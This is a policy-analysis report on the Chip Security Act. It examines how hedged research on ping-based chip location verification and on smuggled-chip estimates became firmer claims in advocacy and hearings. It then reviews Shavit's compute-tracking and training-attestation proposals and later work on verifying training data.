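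The rest comes from network research. A 2022 study by Kohls and a co-author used 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes to locate machines in Europe with a median error of about 100 km, so half the estimates were further off. A 2024 preprint by Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. These measurements are independent of Brass and Aarne, and they make country-level accuracy more believable. But they come from two of the best-connected regions in the world, and the plan includes no comparable measurements for Southeast Asia, where smugglers have often routed chips.

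The plan also proposes a fix for a problem that had concerned Brass and Aarne, that chips in the right place often reply too slowly to pass. The landmarks would ping one another over known distances and use the results, rather than the speed of light in fibre, to draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay. The curve is set so that about 95% of the observed points fall below it. This makes the circles smaller, so more of the chips in the right place would pass.

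The drawback is that the limit is no longer set by physics. Suppose replies from 1,000 km away almost always take at least 20 ms in some region because traffic there takes indirect routes. The curve might then treat a 10 ms reply as coming from at most 500 km away. Yet a smuggler with a straight private cable could reply from 1,000 km away in 10 ms. The plan acknowledges that such attacks are possible with private fibre or satellite links, but says they require significant resources and risk detection. That is probably true for a small reseller, but it is less reassuring for a state-backed buyer of several thousand chips.

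To remove random delays, each landmark would use the fastest of about 20 pings, and officials would act only on a suspicious pattern lasting hours or days. This should deal with congestion, but it would do little for a chip that is where its owner says it is but whose traffic always takes a roundabout route, since its replies would always be late.

Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine has to relay messages for them. The design must prevent that processor from copying the chip's credentials or using them elsewhere.

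The text says, late on, that accuracy in permitted countries "requires empirical validation". The summary again omits the strongest caveat. It says only that the landmark network needs "careful design and testing", under a heading that says the system "achieves sufficient accuracy for anti-smuggling purposes".

### The bill and its first coverage, May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi followed with a House version on 15 May. The bill text cites no research, but journalists who explained the bill consulted the researchers.

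AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), by Scott Mulligan, appeared four days after the House bill. Mulligan interviewed Burga, co-author of the CNAS paper, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The article also cites a report "co-authored by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt" as having argued for a similar approach, but the report's paragraph on the subject gives no source.

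In the article, Mulligan warns that a motivated owner might tamper with the chip, that BIS lacks the staff to follow up, and that location verification "isn't a silver bullet". Mulligan does not mention that a chip that is where its owner says it is may still fail the check because of a slow network.

The article also includes new testimony from Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, who said of the update Nvidia would have to write, "I don't think it would be that much work for them to do." Petrie's opinion is informed but comes from outside Nvidia. AI Frontiers also reported that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system for sending "limited telemetry" (data that a device reports about itself), including location. A willing customer's chip can report its location fairly easily, but export enforcement needs a report that an unwilling customer cannot fake. Nvidia's acknowledgement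 covered only the ability to report location, but later advocates also relied on it to support the claim that the reports could be made impossible to fake.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) recommended Mulligan's article the same month and listed *Superintelligence Strategy* as "our paper". It said location verification would let officials know when a shipment "isn't where it's supposed to be". This is a stronger claim than Brass and Aarne made, since they treated a slow reply only as grounds to investigate. The newsletter did mention further investigation, but as something that would happen after officials learned the chips were missing.

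### The White House AI Action Plan, July 2025

Two months later the claim, or at least interest in it, reached the executive branch. The White House AI Action Plan told agencies to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" in order to keep chips out of countries of concern. This report takes the quotation from Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An agency can "explore" an idea and still reject it, but the word "existing" presupposes that some chips already have usable features.

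Less than a month later, Defense One (2025) left out the hedge and reported that the plan "imposes tracking requirements for advanced chips" and "calls for" location verification features. The passage quoted from the plan does not impose any requirements.

The plan reflected an interest in selling chips as well as tracking them. CNAS (2025) described the administration's new approach as promoting American technology abroad instead of focusing mainly on restriction. Location verification suits that approach because a government that can check where chips are might approve more sales to countries with a smuggling problem. The CNAS working paper had suggested this for the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Burga said "you can have your cake and eat it too". That article describes several tracking methods,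 including GPS and pings, as "relatively mature methods already in use". This is true of the methods in general, but their use on exported AI chips was not yet established.

### A demonstration, and a cost figure that moved

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that developers had "successfully demoed" the ping method on Nvidia H100s, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. The earlier documents had included no test on an AI chip. The demo shows that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, and that an operator may be able to rent landmarks instead of building them. Transformer gave no accuracy figures and no results from attempts to cheat.

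The same article applied a cost estimate to the wrong item. It said that, according to IAPS research, the firmware update "might cost less than a million dollars to roll out", but Brass and Aarne's figure was for landmark servers. A few paragraphs later, Transformer gave a newer IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, compared with under $1 million over several years in the older estimate.

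The higher figure is still small compared with BIS's budget, but someone who saw only the older figure would not know that IAPS had raised its estimate severalfold.

### Campaign pages and a vendor's paper

The strongest wording comes from organisations that were asking Congress to pass the bill. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the Action Fund, has a section headed "Location Verification Is Proven Technology". The Action Fund describes the ping method there as "secure and widely deployed", but also cites "working prototypes on Nvidia chips" as confirmation that it is feasible. A widely deployed technology would be unlikely to need prototypes to show that it is feasible, and Avellar and Grunewald still classed the method as "Novel" in 2026. In a separate endorsement, the Action Fund calls location verification "a proven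 technology that can deploy at scale".

Descriptions of Nvidia's acknowledgement also grew firmer. The AI Frontiers article says Nvidia could feasibly develop telemetry that includes location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's page of myths and facts, *The Chip Security Act*, says Nvidia "admits feasibility" of software-based location verification, and the explainer says Nvidia "agrees it can implement" it.

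The myths page gives the precision as "~50 miles", about 80 km. That is within Brass and Aarne's much wider range and close to the European result in the unsigned plan, but a reader would assume the method is that precise everywhere.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes one good argument on the page, which is that nobody can validate a global deployment without deploying. Trade associations wanted the technology validated at a global scale before any law required it. The Fund called this a Catch-22 and described calls for further study as "a delay tactic". But the staged rollout that CNAS had recommended in January 2024 would produce the missing evidence without waiting for worldwide use.

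In February 2026, GeoComply, which sells software for checking where devices are, published a paper called *The Chip Security Act* with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. The paper concludes that location verification "can effectively track the chips". Its eleven footnotes cover smuggling, export policy and financial sanctions, but not the ping method. It cites as a precedent the banks and cryptocurrency firms that check their users' locations to comply with sanctions. Those checks deal largely with phones and computers, and the paper says that AI chips need a different approach.

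GeoComply acknowledges that network delays are a problem and says "a well-designed system" will improve accuracy, but doesn't say by how much. It is much more confident about security. It calls the chip's key "unextractable" and says that making a chip look closer than it is would be physically impossible. The second claim is correct if the distance limit is based on the speed of light and the right chip is answering. It is wrong if someone extracts the key, which was Scher and Thiergart's main concern, or if the system estimates distance using a curve based on ordinary traffic and the smuggler has a faster line.

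FDD Action, a group that lobbies on foreign policy, wrote directly to members of Congress. Its *Action Alert* (2026), sent in March 2026, urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to vote yes at its markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The alert said location verification mechanisms would "ensure reliable verification" of whether someone had diverted a chip. It cited news reports of smuggling to support the bill, but no technical source. Three weeks later, the group's endorsement page, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), argued that the bill would close an "enforcement gap". FDD Action makes a reasonable case on both pages that BIS needs help, but it assumes that location verification works.

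### A letter, a hearing and an op-ed, spring 2026

On 20 March 2026, Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026) issued a letter from Cotton and Huizenga to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Justice Department had just charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and others with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Cotton and Huizenga asked Lutnick to start requiring "technical anti-diversion solutions" without waiting for Congress to pass their bill. "While no tool is foolproof," they wrote, new methods would let American companies sell with greater peace of mind. The bill's sponsors were more cautious than the groups campaigning for it. But they gave no evidence that the tools are ready, and all eight of their footnotes concern smuggling.

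One detail in the letter does help their case. The accused had allegedly used hair dryers to peel labels off real servers and then stuck the labels on dummies to fool auditors. A ping would detect this better than an inspector who reads labels, because a dummy server cannot produce a reply signed with the missing chip's key.

Four weeks later, the claim entered a hearing record. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, Alperovitch (2026), co-founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that chip geolocation is "the most promising near-term tool" against smuggling. He said he had proposed a solution that "can be easily implemented by AI chip designers" and needs no GPS receiver or communications hardware inside the chip.

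The footnote to that sentence cites Alperovitch's own July 2025 post on X but links to the account rather than the post. For the smuggling cases, Alperovitch cited Justice Department announcements that any committee member could check. The statement describes no test of the solution and does not say how it would behave if the owner tried to defeat it. Smugglers might easily get around a feature even if it is easy for chip designers to add. The proposal may still be sound, and it may owe nothing to Brass and Aarne.

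Alperovitch was restrained about what the bill would accomplish. In the statement, he described location verification as "an investigative tool" that would give exporters, and possibly BIS, more data, but "not an enforcement mechanism on its own". This is close to Brass and Aarne's original idea of a check that shows investigators where to look.

That May, Dorsey (2026), who worked on technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the case to newspaper readers in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Dorsey called the technical methods "already feasible" and cited the H100 demonstration. The commentary also mentions that Nvidia now offers customers an opt-in service for monitoring where their chips are. This confirms what Nvidia said about telemetry in 2025, at least for customers who opt in.

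Dorsey argues in the commentary that if we can "track pizzas and Ubers", we can track AI chips. This comparison is weaker because a delivery driver wants the customer to see where the pizza is, while a smuggler wants to hide the chip. Elsewhere Dorsey conceded that "perfect security may be impossible".

### The supporters' reply

Supporters can defend the bill without calling location verification "proven", because the bill as introduced asks only for techniques that are feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that it "does not mandate a specific technology" and that on-site audits could be used for data centres with no outside connection. The bill text that the Action Fund quotes also rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would limit a chip's functions by location. On this point the bill asks for less than *Superintelligence Strategy*, which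 proposes a chip that can disable itself.

They also argue that an imperfect check still helps. AI Frontiers described it as "a valuable additional layer of defense" that would raise the risk of getting caught. The argument is persuasive about deterrence, since extracting a key or renting a private cable is harder than moving a label, but less so about workload, since BIS would have to pursue false alarms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raised a related doubt about whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions.

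The reply is in tension with the campaign against further study. If the law requires only feasible techniques, someone has to find out which ones are feasible, in which countries and against which owners. The Action Fund relied on prototypes and Nvidia's statement when it called a feasibility study "unnecessary delay", but neither resolves those questions.

| Document | Wording | Source cited for feasibility | Hedges kept or lost |
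|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, December 2024 | "implementable immediately" | Brass and Aarne | Kept "seems" and the need for hardening; lost the roughness of the cost estimate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | "can verify its location" | None | Kept imperfect security; lost "seems" and the open questions |
| Unsigned plan, after December 2024 | "practical, implementable" | Brass and Aarne, network studies, interviews | Kept the need for validation, mostly in the body; lost "seems" |
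| AI Frontiers, May 2025 | "could still be an effective tool" | Burga, Petrie, Hendrycks and colleagues, Nvidia | Kept tampering and staffing limits; lost the failures of honest chips |
| Center for AI Safety newsletter, May 2025 | "would allow export authorities to tell" | None for the claim | Kept the need to investigate; lost the technical limits |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "explore leveraging new and existing" features | None in the passage | Kept "explore", which Defense One then dropped |
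| Transformer, 2025 | "successfully demoed" | IAPS, Petrie, H100 demonstration | Kept practical hurdles; lost what the first cost figure covered |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, undated | "proven technology" | Nvidia, prototypes | Lost nearly all |
| GeoComply, February 2026 | "can effectively track the chips" | None for the ping method | Kept network delays; lost the risk of key extraction |
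| FDD Action, March 2026 | "reliable verification" | None | Lost all |
| Senator Tom Cotton's office, March 2026 | "no tool is foolproof" | None | Kept a general hedge |
| Alperovitch, April 2026 | "easily implemented" | The witness's own post on X | Kept the limited purpose; lost the technical limits |
| Dorsey, May 2026 | "already feasible" | H100 demonstration | Kept imperfect security; lost the failures of honest chips |

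## How did a wide estimate of smuggled chips become a single number?

Location verification is worth requiring only if smugglers are moving a lot of chips, and supporters of the Chip Security Act cited estimates of how many. In June 2025, a witness told a House committee that about 100,000 advanced chips had reached China in 2024. The figure on a later campaign page was 140,000. Both figures come from a single model with an estimated range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

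### The 2023 forecast

The model began as a forecast, when there was little smuggling to count. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for IAPS, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year. For 2025 they estimated 5,500, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000. That estimate applied only if people linked to the Chinese state set out to smuggle on a large scale and the United States added no new countermeasures.

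Three weeks later, Fist and Grunewald gave the estimate in rounder numbers in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), writing that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year "if they aim to do so". Their simulations produced estimates from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and they asked readers to treat the result mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible".

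### How the 2025 model works

By 2025 journalists had found a much larger trade, including single orders of more than 2,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025) used the journalists' reports to estimate how many chips smugglers moved in 2024. CNAS published their working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, on 11 June.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 of them for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Multiplying those averages by the number of listings gives 98,400 chips, which the paper rounds to about 100,000. They called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings were probably fake, and the biggest deals probably never appear on a public website.

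The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In the reseller route, shell companies outside China buy small lots of chips and pass them to vendors inside China. In the cloud route, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending part of each order to China.

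| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller route: vendors in China | 38 | 150 |
| Reseller route: chips per vendor per month | 17 | 1,000 |
| Cloud route: front companies | 1 | 10 |
| Cloud route: chips each front buys per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cloud route: share sent to China | 40% | 99% |

They gave a 75% chance that only the reseller route was in major use, a 20% chance that both routes were, and about a 5% chance that the framework was wrong.

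In a rough calculation, the low values for the reseller route (38 vendors each selling 17 chips a month) give about 7,750 chips a year, and the high values give 1.8 million. The geometric means of the low and high values, about 75 vendors each selling 130 chips a month, give 117,000 a year, which is already close to the published median of about 140,000.

The number of vendors varies by a factor of four and sales per vendor by a factor of almost 60. Press reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month, which Grunewald and Fist used as their low value. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips. Reports of single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips gave Grunewald and Fist a reason to go higher, but they acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about large deals. The median therefore depends heavily on how typical a few reported orders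 were.

Grunewald and Fist wrote that their estimates rest on assumptions drawn from "a small set of public data" and are not a count of confirmed cases. Because they had focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, they also expected their numbers to understate its difficulty, which would make the estimate too high.

### A firmer number inside the paper

Grunewald and Fist were more careful in their report's summary than in its body. The IAPS report on location verification did the reverse, leaving out of its summary caveats that were in the body. In their summary, Grunewald and Fist gave the full range and the median, and wrote that the total "could have ranged" between the two ends. In the body, they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips were smuggled", and a few pages later that it was "more likely than not" that the total was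 over 100,000.

The first wording makes 100,000 the minimum, although the range in the summary starts at 10,000. The second is consistent with a median of 140,000.

The same round number also appears in the paper for other quantities, including the stock implied by the online listings and a Chinese start-up founder's guess at how many Nvidia H100s were in the country. Neither confirms the model's estimate, because the authors distrusted the listings and the founder was guessing at all the H100s in China, not the chips that had arrived in one year.

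CNAS made a smaller mistake on its website. The PDF says that if the true number is "within this distribution", smuggled chips could make up between 1 and 40% of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024. On the web page, CNAS (2025) kept the 1 to 40% range but changed the condition to "close to the median" and "could" to "would". A number close to the median would give a share close to 10%.

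### From the preview to the hearing room

On 19 May 2025, before the paper was published, AI Frontiers previewed the paper's estimate as 100,000 smuggled chips. It called the figure "very imprecise" and said it ranged from tens of thousands to one million, depending on the model's assumptions. The 100,000 may have been the median of an earlier draft, or the threshold that Grunewald and Fist later used in the body of the paper.

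A hedged version was also easy to find on the day of publication, because CNAS's press release announcing the paper included the range, the median and the words "may have been smuggled".

Two weeks later the figure reached Congress. Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, testified at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). In an opening statement, Beall said that a report by CNAS and IAPS "found" that "an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips, about $2 billion worth", had entered China in the previous year. Beall called the figure an estimate but gave no range, and "found" is a strong word for the output of a simulation.

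Beall dropped the remaining hedge during the same hearing. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, asked him how important it was to keep these chips from Chinese companies. Beall referred back to the study and said that "over 100,000 of those chips made their way to China". This is close to Grunewald and Fist's "over 100,000", but without their "more likely than not". He also left out the range, which he could have given in one more clause even in the few minutes a witness has to speak.

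The Center for AI Safety Action Fund used the median instead. On a page that also promoted location verification as proven, it said that "an estimated 140,000" chips worth $5-7 billion had entered China in 2024. It gave a range for the chips' value but not for their number, so a reader could infer from the dollar range that the number was accurate to within about 20%.

Moolenaar (2026) later restored the range in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, telling the same committee that estimates ran from tens of thousands of chips to several hundred thousand. The low end had risen a little from 10,000, but committee members could now see that nobody knew the total.

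| Source | Chips | Range | Value | Implied price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers, May 2025 | 100,000 | Tens of thousands to one million | None | None |
| Grunewald and Fist, summary, June 2025 | Median 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | None | None |
| Grunewald and Fist, body, June 2025 | Over 100,000 | None, but "more likely than not" | "Several billion dollars" | Unclear |
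| Beall, June 2025 | 100,000, then "over 100,000" | None | About $2 billion | $20,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, undated | 140,000 | None | $5-7 billion | $36,000 to $50,000 |
| Moolenaar, April 2026 | None | Tens of thousands to several hundred thousand | None | None |

### Why the dollar values differ

The Action Fund's dollar value for smuggled chips is 2.5 to 3.5 times Beall's, although its chip count is only 40% higher. The rest of the gap comes from a higher price per chip. Neither dollar value appears in the working paper, so someone probably multiplied a chip count by a price.

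A smuggled chip can reasonably be valued at either the manufacturer's price or the black-market price in China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, includes several cases that work out at about $25,000 per H100 at the manufacturer's price. Buyers in China paid about twice as much. For example, one broker's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 each. Beall's implied $20,000 is close to the manufacturer's price, especially if some of the chips were older and cheaper A100s. The Action Fund's upper figure matches the black-market price exactly.

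The manufacturer's price is suitable for estimating how much hardware left the legal market, and the resale price for estimating how much money smugglers could earn.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Prosecutors and journalists uncovered far larger smuggling cases after the CNAS paper appeared. In April 2026, Epoch AI used those cases to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

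One half of the method starts with chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch AI listed the known allegations from 2024 and 2025, which covered about 157,000 chips. Two cases account for 83% of these. The Super Micro prosecution involves about 80,000 chips. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips may not all be in China, so Epoch AI let the number from Megaspeed vary from zero to 50,000.

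Epoch AI then reduced the total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The second adjustment matters more. Epoch AI guessed that about 25% of diversion had been detected, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases really delivered 130,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

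The other half of the method estimates sales inside China. Epoch AI reused the CNAS ranges for the number of vendors and their usual sales, then adjusted them for 2025, so this half is not independent of the earlier work. Grunewald and Fist also commented on the draft.

The two halves gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each, which it acknowledged makes the interval narrower. The low end of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than that of either half (180,000 and 230,000) because two separate draws are seldom both very low. But both halves estimate the same total, and if one is badly wrong, the average can't be used to tell which. The combined interval is therefore probably too narrow.

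Someone who saw 140,000 in 2025 and 660,000 in 2026 might conclude that the first estimate had been far too low. Most of the difference comes from the period and the unit. The CNAS figure counts chips in 2024 alone, while Epoch AI's runs to the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing capacity, so in Epoch AI's case table an A100 counts for about a third of an H100 and the newer B200 for about two and a half. Epoch AI also published the figures that allow a fair comparison:

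| Estimate | Unit | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips | 2024 | 136,000 |
| Epoch AI | Chips | 2024 | 169,000 |
| Epoch AI | Chips | Through 2025 | 466,000 |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents | Through 2025 | 663,000 |

For the same year and unit, the new median is only 24% higher. Epoch AI's interval for 2024, from 66,000 to 440,000 chips, also lies inside the interval of 17,000 to 772,000 that it reports for the CNAS model. This agreement moderately supports the earlier estimate, but the support would be stronger if both halves of the method had used new data.

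### What the prosecutions show

In 2025, people could still dispute that large-scale smuggling was happening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CyberScoop quoted him in an opinion piece after prosecutors had charged six men in three weeks. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports that the White House had also played the problem down.

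The prosecutions are good evidence on this point because they are independent of the CNAS model. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP listed the main ones, including a Florida real estate company that allegedly served as a front, a network that relabelled Nvidia chips with a fictitious brand and declared them as "adapters", and an attempt to order 750 servers worth $170 million through Thai companies. The Super Micro case, at $2.5 billion, is by far the largest.

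That case alone makes the bottom of the CNAS range hard to believe for 2025. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places $510 million worth of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, that is about 16,000 chips, or fewer if most were expensive B200s. If the allegation is true, one group moved more chips in about two months than the low estimate for all of 2024. The case doesn't establish how many chips were smuggled in 2024.

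Adding up the cases doesn't give the total either. The charge sheets mix completed shipments with attempts, and the difference can be large. CyberScoop reported that Hao Global, which pleaded guilty, had exported or tried to export more than 7,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of them as having reached China. Most of the other allegations have not been proved in court. Prosecutions may also rise because investigators are working harder, and they leave out the smugglers who got away.

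Lawmakers could argue for the Chip Security Act from individual cases, without an estimate of the total. In a November 2025 press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar cited a single new indictment as proof that the act was "urgently needed". When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) attributed the bill's "new urgency" to the Super Micro indictment. The committee's April report gives amounts for individual cases but does not estimate the total.

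### Would the low end have changed the decision?

Replacing the range with a single number probably makes no difference to whether the United States should act at all. In 2023 CNAS said the country should tolerate at most tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year, well below what a single AI lab needs. Even 10,000, the low end of the range, is at least ten times that. The limit is CNAS's own judgement, and someone who expects China to keep pace using legal imports and its own chips could reject it. But anyone who accepts it would want stronger enforcement at either end of the range.

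The choice of remedy depends heavily on how many chips were smuggled. At the low end of the estimate, smuggled chips made up about 1% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, and Congress might achieve more by restricting legal sales. At the high end, they made up 40%, and smuggling would be one of the main ways around the export controls.

The range also affects how well a location check would work. Suppose all the smuggled chips fail the check, and so do half of the correctly located ones. If smugglers have taken 10,000 chips out of a million, only about 2% of the chips that fail are smuggled, as in the earlier example. If they have taken 140,000, about 25% are, and the list of failures is far more useful to investigators.

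Grunewald and Fist's own budget argument has the same weakness. They wrote that a larger BIS budget would pay for itself if it led to penalties for 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, "less than two percent" of the estimated total. That percentage is correct for the median estimate, but at the low end of the range BIS would have to catch 21% of the smuggled chips.

Leaving out the range also hid one of the better arguments for the bill, that the government needs to find out how much smuggling there is. Grunewald and Fist recommended location verification partly because it would provide data on this. In 2023, CNAS had proposed a simpler method, in which BIS would keep a register of exported chips and ask the owners of a random sample to produce them at short notice. If 10,000 chips out of a million were missing, 229 random inspections would have a 90% chance of revealing that at least one was missing.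 CNAS thought a pilot might cost less than $1 million.

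## How far have compute tracking and training attestation travelled?

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) also proposed a chip register and random inspections, as part of a more ambitious plan. CNAS wanted inspectors to confirm that an owner still had a chip, whereas Shavit wanted them to find out what the owner had used it to train. Much of the later writing on training attestation draws on this preprint, in which Shavit acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to carry out the central step.

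### Shavit's plan

Shavit wanted governments to be able to check companies at home, and rival states to check one another, without seeing trade secrets. Shavit's model for this was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The plan relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so developers spread them over many. Each chip holds a piece of the unfinished model, and that piece depends on everything that has happened in the training run so far.

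1. An international body keeps a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. Owners report when they resell or lose one.
2. At random moments, built-in software pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. It computes a hash of the copy (a short code that practically no other data would produce) and saves the hash where the owner cannot change it. The moments have to be random because an owner who could predict them would swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
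3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of the chips in the directory. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. The developer has to account for each hash with a matching transcript. To test a transcript, the two sides re-run short stretches of the training on a small, isolated computer cluster that both of them trust.
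6. If the transcript holds up, the inspectors use it to check whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much computation or forbidden data.

Shavit assumed that an owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its electronic security, so inspectors have to examine the chips in person. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice. Ping-based location verification includes no physical inspection that could catch them.

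Shavit was most confident about the directory of chip owners. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so a monitoring body could count the chips as they left the production line and track them to their owners.

### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Suppose there are ten million H100s in the world, and a developer passes a legal limit of 10^25 operations, then trains for another month on about 3,800 of them, which is enough for another 10^25 operations. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 3,800 will have saved at least one that month. About one chip in 2,750 worldwide, a fraction q of roughly 0.00036, would then hold evidence. The chance that s random inspections all miss those chips is (1 − q)^s. Inspectors would need to check about 6,300 chips a month, or 77,000 a year, to reduce that chance to 10%.

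Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because few chips would happen to save a snapshot just after the developer crossed the limit. Inspectors would have to examine 2.4 million chips a year if the limit were the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but only about 6,000 if it were slightly above 10^26 operations.

Faster chips make inspection harder because a developer needs fewer of them for the same training run. Allowing for several years of progress, Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of about 10^25 FLOP would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that inspectors can tell a true training transcript from a false one.

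### What Shavit left unsolved

Shavit named that problem "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" and defined it mathematically, but left finding a secure and efficient method as "an important avenue for future work". Without such a method, a developer could submit an invented history, for example by claiming that a snapshot showed only the random numbers a model starts with before training.

Researchers had already studied a similar problem called proof of learning, in which a developer proves ownership of a model by showing how they trained it. Others had found ways to fool the original method. Shavit's version is harder because the cheater knows the true training history and may be willing to use more resources to fake one than the training required.

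Several other parts were missing. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or modelling the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. The trusted clusters might be hard to maintain. Researchers could not reliably predict a model's abilities from the amount of computation used to train it, so Shavit also left the choice of limits to future work.

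In the limitations section, Shavit called the proposal "a high-level solution design" rather than a "shovel-ready" one. If the open problems proved unsolvable, the design would have to change or offer less. The abstract describes the design as dividing the task into "a series of narrow technical challenges", which implies that work remains but doesn't mention that the plan fails without it.

### Proving what data a model was trained on

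Four months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) wrote in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that the earlier preprint "defines, but does not solve" the transcript problem. They tested their own methods for the slightly easier problem of proving which data produced a model.

In one method, the developer computes a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to generate both the model's random initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single item changes both, so the developer can't easily find a false dataset that would produce the finished model.

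The other method uses memorisation. A model is briefly better at predicting data that it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measured this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on item d,

where W is a saved version of the model and loss is its prediction error. M should jump in the first version saved after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer probably did not use d when they said they did.

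Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four Nvidia A40 chips and used published versions of another model family, Pythia, with up to a billion parameters. Their new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the training, and detected when developers joined two training runs together, made up intermediate versions of the model or skipped part of the declared data.

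Undeclared data is harder to catch, because the verifier does not know which items to test. Re-running a stretch of training can reveal it, but would miss a modest amount added in only a few places. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. It requires the developer to show the verifier confidential data and weights, although Choi and colleagues suggested that a trusted cluster might avoid this. They described their methods as "not provably robust" and warned that several attacks combined might succeed even if each would fail alone. Reuel and colleagues kept that caveat in their catalogue of open problems, noting that the tests covered only single attacks.

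This was new evidence, but it came from models far smaller than the ones governments worry about. In September 2026, Liu and Sharma took the next large step in *Training Witnesses*, testing a working system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The developer's computer records every update to the model in a signed chain, with a compact fingerprint of the weights. The system then replays a few randomly chosen updates to check whether they match. At 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

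Liu and Sharma wanted to make machine-learning papers more trustworthy. Their practical version uses a concealed program to sign the record and assumes that the developer cannot forge or copy that program. This assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but a government trying to evade a treaty would put far more effort into breaking the program.

A perfect record of one model would also contain no information about a model the developer never declared. Shavit pointed this out when suggesting that companies publish hashes of their transcripts. To rule out secret training, inspectors would still need the chip logs and the directory.

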